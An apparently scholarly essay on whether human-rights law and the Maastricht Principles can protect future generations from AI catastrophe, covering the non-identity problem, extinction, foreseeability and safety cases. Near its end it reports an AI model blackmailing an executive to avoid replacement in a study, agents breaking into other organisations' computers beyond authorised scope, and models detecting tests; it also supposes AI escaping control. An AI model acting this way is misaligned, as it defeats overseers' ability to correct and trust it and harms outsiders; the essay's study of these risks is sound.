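Stephen Humphreys, who teaches international law at the London School of Economics, makes the political argument in *Against future generations*, a 2022 article in the *European Journal of International Law*. He objects to framing responsibility for climate change as something the living owe to later generations. He examines the ideas of sacrifice and legacy that accompany this framing, experts' scenarios of the future, and discounting, which means giving costs and benefits less weight the later they occur. He concludes that appeals to future generations blur important boundaries, and that people who make them can neglect urgent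 responsibilities to the living while appearing to accept responsibility for an "abstract unformed future".

A minister in a rich country might say that we must all make sacrifices for our grandchildren, without saying who will make the sacrifices or whose grandchildren will benefit. A farmer in Bangladesh who is losing land to the sea already has a claim against people alive today, and the minister doesn't mention it. Discounting can hide the same claim, because an economist who weighs the total cost of cutting emissions today against the total benefit in 2100 may never ask how either is divided between rich and poor.

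In *No Future for Future Generations*, Jones (2025) makes a related criticism of international environmental law. She argues that lawyers who invoke future generations have only some humans in mind, and no other species, but she also considers whether they could recast the concept.

Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla (2023), in *In Defence of Future Generations*, reply that Humphreys takes too narrow a view of how people talk about later generations. Drawing on Indigenous law, environmental case law and legal practice, they argue that the idea of future generations has "emancipatory power" because it can help reshape international law around justice across time and place. They also want scholars to work with the communities most exposed to climate change, so that the discussion reflects those communities' experience. Wewerinke-Singh helped draft the Maastricht Principles, so she was also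 defending her own project.

The campaign for the International Court's climate opinion supports their reply. Law students in the Pacific islands started it, and Vanuatu, a country already threatened by rising seas and stronger storms, led it at the UN. The campaigners helped to include future generations in the questions put to the court, so they evidently did not think that mentioning them would weaken the claims of living people.

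Peter Lawrence, a law scholar at the University of Tasmania, replied to Humphreys separately and argued that international law must respond to the reality of future generations. There is a good case for this, because although later people are abstract in that nobody can name them, a builder who knows that his dam will fail in 130 years can be confident that somebody will be living below it. Humphreys (2023) responded to both replies in *Taking future generations seriously*.

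The dispute depends partly on whether thinking about later generations leads people to do less for the living, a factual question that legal scholarship is not well placed to answer. Even if Humphreys is right about the effects of the rhetoric, the unborn could still have claims, because a statement can be true and still distract people. His argument is a better reason to be suspicious of politicians who mention only the future than to leave later generations out.

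### Principle 7

The Maastricht drafters answer this kind of criticism in Principle 7, which deals with obligations within and between generations together. They reason that human-rights violations tend to pass from parents to children in groups that are already disadvantaged. If a government lets a mining company poison the land of an Indigenous people, the harm continues for that people's descendants. Basson and colleagues explain that future generations will therefore include distinct groups and peoples, some of them at special risk because of injustice today.

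The preamble makes the connection more strongly, stating that remedying injustice within the present generation is "essential to achieving justice between generations" and that doing so requires states to meet their obligations abroad, including when they regulate multinational companies. Principle 7 also requires states to secure children's rights now and to avoid jeopardising those children's rights later in life. This partly addresses Nolan's concern.

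This is a good answer when the two kinds of injustice have the same cause. Cleaning up the mine helps both the people living beside it and their descendants. The answer is less helpful when a government has to choose between them, because a million euros spent on a safer waste store for the 2150s cannot also pay for a clinic this year. Principle 7 rules out neglecting either group, but the connection between their interests cannot determine how much each should get.

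The connection is also looser for some dangers from AI. A biased hiring system could entrench disadvantage for generations, which fits the drafters' reasoning well. But human extinction would kill rich and poor alike, and a more equal society could still build an uncontrollable system. Even so, inequality may affect who decides to take that risk.

### An AI catastrophe within a lifetime

Suppose that an AI system escaped its developer's control in 2045 and killed most of humanity. Most people alive today would still be living then, and each of them has a right to life. If the danger is foreseeable enough to fall within due diligence, their rights alone require the developer to consider it.

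Counting the unborn would hardly change how severe human extinction is under the UN Guiding Principles, because it would kill about eight billion living people and nobody could put that right. A company that ranked its risks by severity would already have to put this one at or near the top. The company can also consult living people, or at least organisations that speak for them.

This version of the argument also has an appeal outside the law. Critics of the AI companies often complain, much as Humphreys does about the climate, that talk of extinction draws attention from harms such as discriminatory software and badly paid data work. An argument from living people's right to life is less open to this objection, because the people at risk from a catastrophe in 2045 include people AI already harms. Critics and supporters of the argument could still disagree about which danger a company should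 spend its money on.

Going to court would be harder, because the argument about freedom in *Neubauer* depends on a fixed carbon budget, and there is no comparable fixed amount of safe AI development for companies to use up. Article 20a would not help either, since it concerns the natural environment and animals.

The duty to protect life is a better basis. The Bundesverfassungsgericht accepted that existing rights require the state to prevent environmental damage of "apocalyptic proportions". It cited its own 1978 decision on a dangerous technology, the fast-breeder nuclear reactor, for the point that a law can endanger rights long before any harm occurs. But the court upheld the nuclear law in 1978, and in *Neubauer* it found no breach of the duty to protect life. A government that passed a moderately serious AI law might satisfy the same test.

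Under *KlimaSeniorinnen*, an individual applicant must also show that she is exposed to unusually intense harm, which is hard when a risk of extinction threatens everybody about equally. An association might sue instead, but the European Court justified its generous rule on associations by the special features of climate change, so it would have to extend that rule to AI.

These obstacles to suing a state do not reduce a company's own responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles, which applies whether or not anyone can bring a case.

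### Harm after everyone now alive has died

The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so unless lifespans increase greatly, a harm that begins after about 2150 will affect nobody alive today.

Suppose a company sells AI systems to governments, which gradually hand over more of their work to them. For more than a century the systems do this work well, and people can still overrule them. In the 2150s, people permanently lose that control because of a choice the company made in the original design. By then, everyone who was alive when the company made the choice has died with their rights intact. If only those people's rights count, the company had no adverse impact to prevent, even if it was certain of the outcome.

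A defender of relying on the living can reply that people alive in 2100 will have rights of their own, that some of them will live into the 2150s, and that they can demand that someone repair the systems. This is reasonable if repair is still possible in 2100, but it fails if the original design made the flaw impossible to correct. In that case only the company could have prevented the harm, and it had to act before any of the victims existed. The Bundesverfassungsgericht let its complainants sue early because of irreversibility, but those complainants, unlike the victims here, were already alive.

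The living and the unborn can also have different interests when a catastrophe might come much sooner. A 60-year-old with an incurable disease may reasonably accept some risk of disaster if faster AI development gives her a better chance of a cure. People born in 2150 have less reason to accept that risk. They would probably have the cure even if developers took an extra thirty years to make their systems safe, whereas a disaster could mean that they never lived. A company that considered only living people could therefore justify more haste than one that also considered future people.

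This view also implies that a disaster in which AI kills everyone is only slightly worse than one in which it kills all but a few million people, who rebuild over the following centuries. Measured by the rights of people now alive, the only difference is those few million deaths. Most people would regard the two disasters as very different, and anyone who thinks the first is far worse must be counting the loss of all the people who would have come later.

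## Whether an unborn person can be wronged, and whether extinction wrongs anyone

It is hard to explain how anyone can wrong a person who does not exist, and harder if that person never will. This is a problem for the obvious explanation of why extinction might be so much worse than a disaster with survivors, which is that it wrongs all the people who would have lived later. The Maastricht Principles seem suited to expressing that explanation, since they give future people rights of their own.

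### The non-existence objection

The philosopher Richard De George argued in 1981 that future generations cannot have rights because they do not yet exist, and so cannot have anything. He thought this followed from the present tense of "to have". Wilfred Beckerman and Joanna Pasek made the same argument in a 2001 book. The Project Syndicate article *The Myth of Inter-generational Justice* likewise argues that unborn people lack rights just as they lack legs, hair and "a taste for Mozart".

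Beckerman and Pasek accept that we have moral duties concerning later people but deny that those people have rights. They themselves raised the most awkward case for this view. Suppose somebody buries a bomb with a timer set for 200 years. It will harm many people, but Beckerman and Pasek deny that it violates their rights, because the victims did not exist when he buried it. This is hard to accept, because if he had set the timer for an hour, he would have violated the right to life of whoever was standing nearby, and it is not clear why a longer timer should make a difference.

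The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies that the bomber can violate rights that do not exist yet. The victims will have rights when they are alive, and what he does now can damage the interests those rights will protect. Griffith (2017), in *The Rights of Future Persons and the Ontology of Time*, makes the same point by dating the bomber's duty to 2026 and the victims' right to 2226.

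Griffith bases this on eternalism, a theory of time on which past, present and future people are equally real, just as people in Paris and Lagos are equally real. The reply does not depend on eternalism, because someone who believes that only the present exists can still believe that the bomb will kill people and that they will have a right to life when it does.

Judges have accepted similar reasoning in ordinary injury claims. In 1977 the Supreme Court of Illinois let a girl sue a hospital for injuries caused when it gave her mother the wrong type of blood, years before the girl was conceived.

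Some philosophers go further and hold that the rights exist already. Joel Feinberg argued in 1974 that future people are certain to have interests, and that the living can protect those interests now. *The Rights of Future People* (Elliot, 1989) argues that a right can exist before the person who holds it, and that it constrains the living whoever that person turns out to be. Giacomo Floris (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that people in the distant future have some rights today as "expected persons", but that these are generally weaker than the rights of the living. This compromise is incompatible with the Maastricht Principles, because Principle 6 gives future generations equal enjoyment of all human rights.

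The Maastricht Principles claim that someone born in 2150 holds rights today, but Principle 25 does not depend on that claim, at least for companies. A company that assesses a dam already has to consider whoever will be living below it when it bursts, including a child born the year after the assessment. The child needs to have rights only by the time the water reaches her. The weaker claim that future people will have rights when the harm occurs is therefore enough for Principle 25, and it is much easier to defend.

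De George made a related argument about things that run out, holding that people can have a right only to what is available when they are conceived. Beckerman and Pasek compare future people to a boy whose toy another boy has destroyed. They argue that the owner may deserve compensation but can no longer have a right to the toy, since nobody could give it to him.

By this reasoning, if a company's AI system permanently ended human control of government in 2140, people born in 2150 would have no right to govern themselves, because self-government would no longer be possible. Strangely, people would have less ground for complaint the more thoroughly the company destroyed something. Griffith avoids this result by asking whether it was possible to satisfy the right when somebody had the duty. The company could have preserved human control when it designed the system, so it does not matter that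 nobody can restore it in 2150.

### The non-identity problem

The buried bomb is an easy case because it lies in the ground for two centuries without affecting who is born. Most large decisions do affect who is born, and the British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) how much trouble this causes.

In the earlier example, a company's AI systems gradually take over the work of governments, until a design flaw causes people to lose control in the 2150s. Suppose the company released the product in 2030, and would have found and fixed the flaw if it had waited until 2032.

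Every person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If your parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Releasing the product in 2030 affects which jobs people take, where they live and what time they get home, so some couples meet who otherwise wouldn't have, and others conceive on different days. Their children have children of their own, and the differences spread. Hardly anyone alive in the 2150s would have existed if the company had waited.

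It is easy to underestimate how much a policy can affect who is born. The European Commission found that Erasmus, the EU's student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million births. Most of those people would probably not exist if their parents had stayed at home.

In this scenario, a woman born in 2155 has friends and enough to eat, and she is glad to be alive, but she and her fellow citizens can never change how they are governed. On the usual understanding of harm, an act harms someone only if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. If the company had waited, she would not have been born, so the early release did not make her worse off. The same is true of nearly everyone around her. The company seems to have done something terrible, but it is hard to find anybody it has harmed.

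The problem does not depend on AI. *Justice Unconceived* (2017), a note in a Yale law journal, presents it as a choice between two policies, Depletion and Conservation. Under Depletion, people in 2200 have fewer resources and more disease, but their lives are still worth living, and they would not have existed without the policy.

The English Court of Appeal also faced a version of this problem in 1982, when it rejected a claim by a girl disabled by rubella before birth. She argued that her mother's doctor should have given her mother the chance to end the pregnancy, but the judges would not compare the girl's life with never having lived. The Illinois girl's claim avoided this difficulty because her judges assumed that, without the hospital's mistake, the same girl would have been born healthy.

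#### A minimum that everyone is owed

The most promising reply changes the definition of harm. On the threshold account, which the philosopher Lukas Meyer and others have developed, an act can harm someone by bringing her into existence below a minimum that everyone is owed, even if she is no worse off than she would otherwise have been. The agent must have caused her condition and, if the agent could not avoid causing harm, must have failed to minimise it. On this account, the company harmed the woman born in 2155, because she lacks political rights that everyone should have and the company could have waited.

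This suits human-rights law, which sets minimums of this kind. The philosopher Simon Caney interprets human rights this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But an adverse impact is usually defined as something that "removes or reduces" a person's ability to enjoy her rights, which is less helpful because the company's lawyer could argue that the woman never had any political control, so nobody removed it.

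The lawyer's reading would have an absurd result for people alive today. A child born into debt bondage at the brick kiln where her parents met would not exist without the kiln, but no competent auditor would clear its owner of harming her. It makes more sense to compare her situation with what she is entitled to, and we can do the same for the woman born in 2155.

The kiln example also helps answer another objection. Someone glad to be alive would presumably give up any right whose protection would have prevented her birth, so perhaps nobody has wronged her. But people can complain about an act without wishing it had never happened. The child may be glad that her parents met and still have a claim against the man who kept them at the kiln.

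Another worry is that the threshold account leaves out some obvious harms. A thief who takes a rich man's new convertible clearly harms him, even though the man remains far above any reasonable minimum. Meyer's solution is to count an act as harming someone if it either makes her worse off or leaves her below the threshold.

This solution treats the living and the unborn somewhat unequally. The living can object to any loss, while people whose existence depends on the decision can object only if they fall below the minimum. If AI left everyone in the 2150s comfortable but much poorer than people could have been by then, none of them would have a complaint. This inequality matters less for due diligence than it would for a full theory of justice, since human rights do not promise anyone the best possible life.

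The inequality could also affect priorities. Parfit imagined a government that can fund only one of two medical programmes. One treats foetuses for a rare condition, and the other advises women to postpone conception until they no longer carry it. Each would prevent the same number of disabilities. Parfit thought it made no moral difference which one the government cancelled, although cancelling the first leaves particular children worse off and cancelling the second changes which children are born. But if there are two kinds of harm, the untreated child has suffered both, while the child conceived too early has suffered only one. A company might take this as a reason to put living people first. That would be hard to reconcile with Principle 6, under which giving less value to future lives is a form of discrimination.

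#### Groups and whoever comes later

Another way round the problem is to give the right to a group, as Weiss did. A nation remains the same nation whichever babies are born into it. If the Netherlands loses control of its government in the 2150s, the Dutch as a people are worse off than they would have been, even if no individual Dutch person is. International law already recognises self-determination as a right of peoples, so this reply works well for a loss of political control, but less well for torture or hunger, where the victim is more naturally an individual.

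*Community and the Rights of Future Generations* (1992), a reply to Elliot, relies even more on groups. It argues that obligations to later people rest on a community that spans generations, so rights alone cannot explain them. That may describe what a nation owes its own descendants, but it is a less obvious basis for what a software company in California owes to people in Lagos in 2155.

Elliot holds that the duty is owed to whoever turns out to be alive. Most safety rules work this way. A builder has to make a staircase safe for anyone who may use it, even without knowing who they will be. But the people who fall down an unsafe staircase would have existed without it. Elliot's reply therefore still needs the threshold account, or something like it, to explain why people can object to a decision without which they would not exist.

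One can also accept that the company harmed nobody and still condemn it, because a world of free people is better than a world of people who have lost control. Many philosophers think some impersonal judgement of this kind is unavoidable. But such a judgement gives the woman born in 2155 no right against the company, so it cannot bring her within human-rights due diligence.

### The residents of Mumbai in 2180

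In their Commentary, Basson and colleagues deal with this subject in a few sentences. They cite Parfit on the non-identity problem for the fact that nobody can identify the particular people who will be alive in the future, and reply that this does not rule out duties towards them, because one can still specify a class. Their example, taken from Coomans and others, is the residents of Mumbai at the end of 2180. They argue that if those residents will foreseeably be denied fundamental rights unless the living refrain from some conduct, the living have human-rights obligations to them.

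Referring to future people as a class solves the problem of not knowing who will live in Mumbai in 2180, just as "anyone who uses the stairs" does for the builder. It doesn't solve Parfit's problem, which would remain even if we had a complete list of the residents' names, because a different decision today would change who is on it. If the living refrain from the harmful conduct, Mumbai's residents in 2180 will enjoy their rights, but they will mostly be different people from those who would otherwise have lived there.

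The drafters could repair the argument fairly easily. They refer to the denial of fundamental rights, which is a threshold, so they could say that a person can suffer such a denial even if she would not otherwise have existed. Or they could treat the city's population as a group that is worse off under one choice than the other. Their definition of future generations allows both accounts. The threshold account is better for most rights, because it gives the claim to the person who goes hungry or is tortured.

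All of these replies assume that somebody will be living in Mumbai in 2180.

### Extinction in 2045

Principle 1 covers generations that "will exist". If humanity dies out, the generations that would have followed will not exist, so on a literal reading they are not future generations and nobody has violated their rights. This is an inference from the wording, and the drafters may not have intended it.

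Suppose, as before, that an AI system escapes its developer's control in 2045, but this time it kills everyone. Basson and colleagues cite a UN projection of more than 10 billion births by the end of the century, or about 130 million a year. At that rate, roughly 2.5 billion people will be born from 2027 to 2045. They don't exist yet but will, so they are future generations under Principle 1. The catastrophe would kill all of them except those who had already died of other causes, and the oldest would be 18.

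These children would make up about a quarter of the people alive in 2045. A company that followed the Maastricht Principles would have to count them, while one that considered only people alive today would not. But neither company would count the people who would have been born from 2046 onwards, about seven billion by 2100 and possibly a great many more after that.

Earlier extinction would therefore destroy more of humanity's future but, oddly, leave fewer future people with a claim. If it came in 2030, only about half a billion people who are unborn today would be among the victims.

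A permanent tyranny would wrong far more unborn people than extinction would. Suppose that in 2045 a small group uses AI to take control of every government, and that nobody can ever remove it. Nobody dies, but 130 million people a year are born without political freedom. Each of them exists and has rights, so the number of victims grows for as long as the tyranny lasts.

A pandemic with survivors falls in between. Suppose terrorists use an AI system to design a virus that kills nine people in ten. The survivors have 15 million children a year and take 60 years to restore clean water and basic medicine, so about 900 million people are born before then. Most of them would never have existed without the pandemic, so their claims depend on the threshold account, under which they have been wronged. If the virus had killed the survivors too, these 900 million people would never have been born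 and would not be counted as victims.

The deaths alone would make both viruses a priority, but the rights of people born afterwards count only against the virus that leaves survivors, not the one that kills everyone. It would be absurd for a company to regard the deadlier virus as better in this respect.

The problem remains when extinction is only a risk. A company can know in advance only that its system might cause extinction. If it does, the people who would have been born afterwards never exist, and if it does not, they are born and extinction has not hurt them. Either way, the risk has not left any of them worse off or below a threshold.

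The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that the threshold account, under which future people have a right to a sufficient standard of living, may give no reason to prefer a future in which people live far above that standard to one with no people.

### Could the Principles protect people who never live?

The Maastricht drafters did not mean to leave extinction out. Explaining the principle on AI, Basson and colleagues warn that some forms of AI development "may pose serious threats to human existence", and they describe weapons of mass destruction as an existential risk to human life. Principle 9, as Liebenberg and colleagues drafted it, requires particular precaution where conduct threatens "the Earth's ability to sustain human life".

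On the literal reading, these passages still protect people born before the catastrophe, including the 2.5 billion children in the 2045 example, and they cover disasters that leave survivors. But if future generations are only those that will exist, the passages give no claim to anyone whom extinction prevents from existing.

A court could interpret "will exist" more broadly, to mean the people who would exist if nobody prevented it. That reading would include the later billions again, but it would also imply that people have a right to be born. Few philosophers accept such a right. If it existed, any couple who decided against having a child could be accused of violating it, and governments could use it to restrict contraception and abortion. OpenGlobalRights notes that people could misuse the rights of future generations against women's reproductive autonomy, and that the Maastricht Principles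 contain an explicit safeguard for this reason.

Feinberg accepted that if everyone agreed to stop having children, the end of the species would be a tragedy but would violate nobody's rights. An AI catastrophe is different for the people it kills, because none of them agreed to it. But on Feinberg's view, it would still not violate the rights of the people who would otherwise have been born later.

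The rights of peoples partly solve this problem. Under the African Charter, all peoples have a right to existence. Under the Genocide Convention, measures to prevent births within a group count as genocide if those responsible intend to destroy the group. International law can therefore treat the loss of a people's future as a wrong to that people, without treating the children it never had as victims. A company that wiped out humanity by accident would lack the intent that genocide requires, but it would have ended the existence of every people on Earth. Extending these rules to an accident would be a big step, and the wronged peoples would be those existing in 2045, but it would let a lawyer argue that the loss from extinction goes beyond the lives of the people who die.

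### What else is wrong with extinction

Philosophers who think extinction is uniquely bad have mostly not relied on rights. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expected most people to disagree. His reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for at least another billion years.

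This explains the intuition about survivors better than any account of rights does. But it is a judgement about how much value the world would lose, so it gives nobody a claim. And if the loss consists of all the good lives that people would have lived, so that every additional life worth living makes the world better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one that flourishes. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion and spent much of his career trying to avoid it.

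Johann Frick argues in a 2017 article that humanity is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as a species or a great work of art may be, and that the proper response is to preserve it. His argument gives a reason to prevent extinction but not to have as many children as possible. That reason isn't based on a right, unless humanity as a whole can hold one.

Other accounts start from how extinction affects the living. Samuel Scheffler asks you to imagine that you will live a full life but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He suggests that many activities, from cancer research to writing a novel, would then seem pointless, because people pursue them on the assumption that others will come afterwards. If he is right, the living depend on future generations more than they realise. One could try to derive from this a right of the living to have successors, but Scheffler's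 argument is about what people value, and it applies mainly when they know what is coming, since an extinction that took everybody by surprise would not make their projects seem pointless beforehand.

Catriona McKinnon, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, argues that anyone who creates or speeds up a process that could cause extinction undermines human security, even if extinction never happens, because people need some security over time to live lives they value. This is closer to the language of human rights, and it would apply to a developer as soon as it built a system dangerous enough to kill everyone. But only people who exist while the danger lasts lose security, so her account does not fill the gap in Principle 1.

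Elizabeth Finneron-Burns gives the most restrictive account of why extinction would be wrong, based on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot reject anything. In her 2017 article *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* she concludes that causing extinction is wrong because of the pain, early death and distress it brings to people who do exist, and not because it prevents later lives or ends civilisation. Her account is the closest to a claim of right, but it also implies that an extinction that killed nobody early and distressed nobody would wrong no one. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject it.

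One argument would give living people a right concerning the distant future. The philosopher Anca Gheaus holds that each generation of adults owes its children what they will need to raise children of their own, and the chance to give those children the same opportunity. Since every generation of parents needs to be able to pass this on, she argues that adults have a duty to children who already exist to leave enough for indefinitely many generations. If a company in 2030 made a decision that would cause extinction in 2160, it would break this duty to children alive in 2030, even though all of them would be dead by 2160.

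Gheaus's argument is attractive because it avoids both the non-existence objection and the non-identity problem, but it is weaker for distant generations. A child has a strong interest in being able to raise a family, and probably in her own children being able to do so. It is much less certain that her interest in what happens to her descendants in 2160 is strong enough to impose a duty on a company.

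It may be easier to explain why extinction is wrong without appealing to a right. Meyer argues that the living have a duty not to wilfully destroy what earlier generations left them, or the conditions for projects that look to the future. They owe this duty to past and present people, though later people would benefit. His version would not cover a company that was merely reckless, but a legislature could draft a wider duty. The view that the living owe duties without matching rights has trouble explaining what is owed to the woman born in 2155. It deals better with extinction, because a duty that states owe to one another does not require a victim among people who will never be born.

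## Whether an AI catastrophe is foreseeable enough to count

Nobody can expect a company to prevent an unforeseeable harm, whether the victims are alive or unborn. The Maastricht Principles therefore count future people as victims only if they face a "substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk" of a violation. Principle 16, as Liebenberg and colleagues drafted it, applies a similar test to states' own conduct. A state must not create a substantial risk that it foresees "or ought reasonably to foresee", so it cannot excuse itself by failing to look for the risk.

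The Commentary defines "substantial" as significant and more than detectable, though the harm need not reach the higher level of "serious". A "hypothetical future harm" or a "theoretical possibility" does not qualify.

People have discussed extinction from AI so widely that no developer can claim never to have considered it. It is harder to say whether the risk is substantial or only theoretical.

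### Teitiota, Billy and Urgenda

The Commentary's wording about theoretical possibilities comes from a case about rising seas. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020) concern Ioane Teitiota, who moved from Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific country, to New Zealand in 2007. New Zealand refused him asylum and deported him in 2015. He complained that the deportation violated his right to life, because salt water was spoiling wells and crops in Kiribati and land shortages were causing deadly disputes. A New Zealand tribunal had found him entirely credible but considered the danger to his life a matter of "conjecture or surmise".

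The committee, which hears complaints under the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights, agreed to consider Teitiota's case because he had shown a real risk. It then rejected his claim. It accepted that the sea would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable, which he expected within 10 to 15 years, but it thought this left time for Kiribati and other countries to protect or relocate the population. It also looked only for clear errors by the New Zealand authorities, so it did not reassess the danger.

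Two members dissented. One, Duncan Laki Muhumuza of Uganda, thought the threat to Teitiota's life was already "real, personal and reasonably foreseeable", as Common Dreams (2020) reported.

In *Billy v. Australia* (2022), Indigenous people from four small islands in the Torres Strait complained that Australia had done too little about climate change. The UN Human Rights Committee held that the risk to them was more than theoretical because flooding and erosion had already harmed them. They predicted that their islands would become uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years, but the committee rejected their claim under the right to life. It pointed to the defences Australia was building, including a sea wall more than a kilometre long on the island of Boigu.

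The case note *C.C.P.R., 21 July 2022, Daniel Billy and Others v Australia* explains that Australia still had time to save the islanders' lives, but that its delay had violated their rights to home, private life, family life and culture. The Commentary uses *Billy* to illustrate the Maastricht threshold without mentioning that the right-to-life claim failed.

These cases make it harder to apply the Principles to AI. In both, the committee took seriously a forecast of disaster within 15 years but found no violation of the right to life, because someone might prevent the disaster. An AI developer could likewise argue that researchers and governments have years to make advanced systems safe.

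The Dutch Supreme Court's decision in *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019) is more helpful to them. Urgenda, a campaigning foundation, wanted the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. Under European human-rights law, a state must act against a "real and immediate risk" to life, and the Dutch government argued that climate change was too general a danger to qualify. The court disagreed, holding that a risk is "immediate" if it directly threatens people, even if the harm is decades away. A "sufficiently genuine possibility" of that harm was enough to require suitable measures.

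The court had in mind Dutch residents who were already alive, many of whom would face the effects of climate change in their own lifetimes. The Commentary goes further than the judges did by applying their definition of "immediate" to people not yet born.

The Dutch and UN decisions conflict less than they appear to. In *Urgenda*, waiting made the problem harder to solve, because every year of high emissions used up more of the remaining carbon budget. In the Pacific cases, the committee believed that the authorities could use the time to build defences or move people. How soon a harm will occur therefore matters less than whether anyone can still prevent it later.

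If a dangerous system gives clear warnings and its operators can switch it off, the developer can rely on *Teitiota*, but if governments come to depend on a system with a flaw that nobody can correct afterwards, the case is closer to *Urgenda*.

### Prevention and precaution

Prevention applies to known risks. A chemical company that knows its solvent causes cancer must keep it out of the groundwater. Precaution applies earlier, when an initial assessment leaves real uncertainty about whether something is harmful. If the solvent is new but closely resembles a known carcinogen, the company should act before its workers fall ill.

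The duty of precaution applies on weaker evidence than the duty of prevention, but only when the potential harm is graver. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states must act on "plausible indications" of severe and irreversible environmental damage, whereas the duty of prevention covers any significant damage.

Principle 9, the Maastricht principle on precaution, applies when there are "reasonable grounds for concern", which is an easier test to meet than the one for victims. A state might therefore have to guard against an AI danger before any future person counted as a victim of it. The Commentary blurs this difference by saying that the test for victims reflects Principle 9.

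The drafters state that Principle 9 applies beyond the environment, but most of the authorities they cite concern pollution, natural resources or public health. In a 2023 case about La Oroya, a smelting town in Peru, the Inter-American Court held that uncertainty about how pollution had affected particular residents was no reason to delay protecting them. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of how a future AI system might kill people. Extending precaution to AI is reasonable, since waiting for proof could also be fatal there, but a court that did so would be developing the law.

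### What a developer would have to prove

Under Principle 9, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity, and it grows with the size and permanence of the possible harm. Most countries already regulate medicines this way, requiring manufacturers to show that a drug is safe and effective before they sell it. By contrast, AI developers mostly decide for themselves when a system is safe enough to release, and critics have to show that it is dangerous.

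European human-rights law contains a milder version of the rule. The Dutch Supreme Court quoted a judgment about air pollution from a plant in Georgia. That judgment required the state to justify, with "detailed and rigorous data", why some people should bear a heavy burden for everyone else's benefit, but it did not require the plant's owner to prove that the plant was harmless.

An AI developer could try to meet the stricter burden with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs have long had to write them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer could use. The developer might show that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would contain it even if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try.

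As its systems improve, a developer can no longer argue that they are too weak to cause a catastrophe. To argue that they can be trusted, it would need a reliable way to find out what aims they have, and nobody has one yet. Much therefore depends on the safeguards. A regulator would want independent testers to attack them and the developer to show what would happen if they failed.

No developer could prove that a catastrophe was impossible, so a literal reading of Principle 9 would amount to a ban. Regulators in other industries avoid this by setting a tolerable level of risk. The American nuclear regulator, for example, has used a benchmark of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can check a reactor against this benchmark because they know how often pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable data.

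Theory can sometimes replace experience. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the explosion would not set the atmosphere on fire. They understood the physics well enough to rely on the answer, but no one understands advanced AI systems well enough to make a similar calculation.

### The evidence of danger

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, is AI's closest equivalent to the UN climate panel's assessments. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They concluded that the systems of the time lacked the ability to escape human control altogether, but were improving at relevant tasks, such as working for long periods without supervision. They also found that models had become better at detecting when they were being tested. This makes test results weaker evidence of safety, and they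 are the main evidence developers have.

Experiments have produced some of the behaviour people worry about. In a 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave AI models access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of trials. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the figure is not an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

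In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond their authorised scope during security tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The incidents show that a developer can lose track of what its agents are doing and that outsiders can suffer as a result, but not that the agents were seeking power or could have prevented people from shutting them down.

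The companies' own safety assessments are mostly reassuring about particular models. In 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. This is useful evidence about that model but little evidence about more capable successors. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, although it had outside reviewers.

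Company leaders have been less reassuring about the future. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. A year later, he and Sam Altman of OpenAI briefed the UN Security Council on the dangers of AI. They know their systems better than most outsiders do, but they may also gain from describing their products as very powerful. For the legal test, their statements matter more as admissions than as forecasts, because a company whose chief executive has publicly warned of disaster would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

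The best-known survey of researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They were asked in late 2023 for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent.

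### Reasons for doubt

Only about 15 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. The question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent was for extinction. When AI Impacts asked other respondents about the same outcomes resulting from a failure to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. A failure of control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so its probability should have been lower.

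Forecasters with a good record are much less worried than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. They spent months exchanging arguments and hardly persuaded each other. Superforecasters have mostly proved themselves on questions with answers that became known within a few years, so it isn't clear how far their skill extends to this one.

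The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to all such numbers. They argued in a 2024 essay that a useful probability needs either a record of similar events, such as an insurer's file of house fires, or a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to predict an asteroid's path. Estimates of extinction from AI have neither. In their view, an estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction reflects how worried somebody feels, and a government should not treat it like a 5 per cent chance of a flood.

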